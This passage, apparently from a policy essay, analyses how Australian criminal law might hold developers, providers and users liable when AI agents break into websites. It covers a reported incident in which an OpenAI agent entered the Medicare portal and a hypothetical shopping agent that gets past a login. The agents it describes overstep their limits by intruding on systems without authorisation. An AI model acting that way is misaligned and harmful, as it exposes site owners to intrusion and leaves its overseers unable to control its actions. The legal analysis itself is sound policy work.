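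Those laws apply only if somebody else has first committed a crime, such as paying a bribe. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so an offence copied directly from the bribery laws would never apply to an agent that acted on its own. Tech Policy Press therefore proposes tying the new offence to the harm. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's systems, but not that the machine's conduct met the definition of a crime. The company would answer for its own failure, which is fairer than blaming it for an intention it never had. If the company also had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, as under the bribery laws, the burden of proof would fall on the side that holds the evidence.

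However, nobody yet knows which precautions are reasonable for an agent. A company can look up how to vet a sales representative, but the methods for containing capable agents are new and have failed at leading laboratories. Prosecutors might call any safeguard unreasonable once it has failed, or companies might treat a checklist as a complete defence. The planned Australian standards could help, because a court could start by asking whether the company had followed them.

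Tying the offence to harm also means, oddly, that it might not cover the Medicare breach, which caused so little. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws. A serious offence probably should not cover an intrusion that exposed no personal data. Administrative penalties for weak security and late reporting would suit the breach better, with the failure-to-prevent offence reserved for agents that do major damage.

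Any criminal offence could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Services Australia learned about the breach from OpenAI, and Kwon flew to Sydney to answer questions about it. A company that expected charges might have sent its lawyers instead, or might never have searched billions of records for incidents that nobody had noticed. One solution is to bar prosecutors from using a company's report against it if the company reported promptly, while still allowing other evidence and severe penalties for concealment.

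Of the four approaches, failure to prevent best fits a large developer, because it concerns decisions the company itself made. To cover foreign developers, Australia would have to write the offence to apply when the harm occurs in Australia, since the failure itself would usually happen abroad. Australia might also find American authorities less willing to help, because the United States has no equivalent offence and some forms of cooperation require one.

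### A developer's agent and a shopper's agent

OpenAI was the developer, the provider and the user when its agent entered the Medicare portal. It chose the task, decided which safeguards to leave out and kept the logs. In the lens example, the user and the provider are separate parties, and the model developer may be a third.

Australia's computer offences can apply to the user in Toronto as easily as to OpenAI, because the intrusion happened on an Australian site. But the user wanted to buy lenses, and people who buy a mainstream product can reasonably expect that it will not break into websites, so a court would have little basis for finding intent or even recklessness. This changes if the agent reports that it cannot open a page without getting past the login, and the user approves that step on a confirmation screen. The user then has the necessary intent and very probably the knowledge,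 and could be guilty of a crime.

Someone who downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and leaves it to work overnight is closer to OpenAI's position in June. They have knowingly removed a protection, but they have no security team and may not understand how much difference removing it makes. Recklessness would be a workable test here because it depends on what they actually knew.

An agent's first intrusion may surprise its provider. If the provider then learns from its logs that its agents regularly get past logins when a page is hard to reach, and it changes nothing, each later intrusion looks more reckless. A provider that never reads its logs avoids this knowledge, which is a good reason to give providers a duty to monitor their agents.

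The Australian proposal might not cover the lens provider. It would apply to a company responsible for developing an AI model, but the provider may have licensed its model and added only the browser, the instructions and the permissions that made the intrusion possible. A law aimed at agents should cover whichever company or companies controlled the safeguard that failed.

The owner of the Australian site may never learn about the intrusion. In the week before the inquiry's October hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents. A small provider could not afford such a search and might already have deleted the logs. Even if it found the intrusion, it would need to know whom to tell in each country where its agents had accessed sites. If agents identified themselves to every site, the owner would at least know which company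 to ask, but would still have to notice that something had got past the login.
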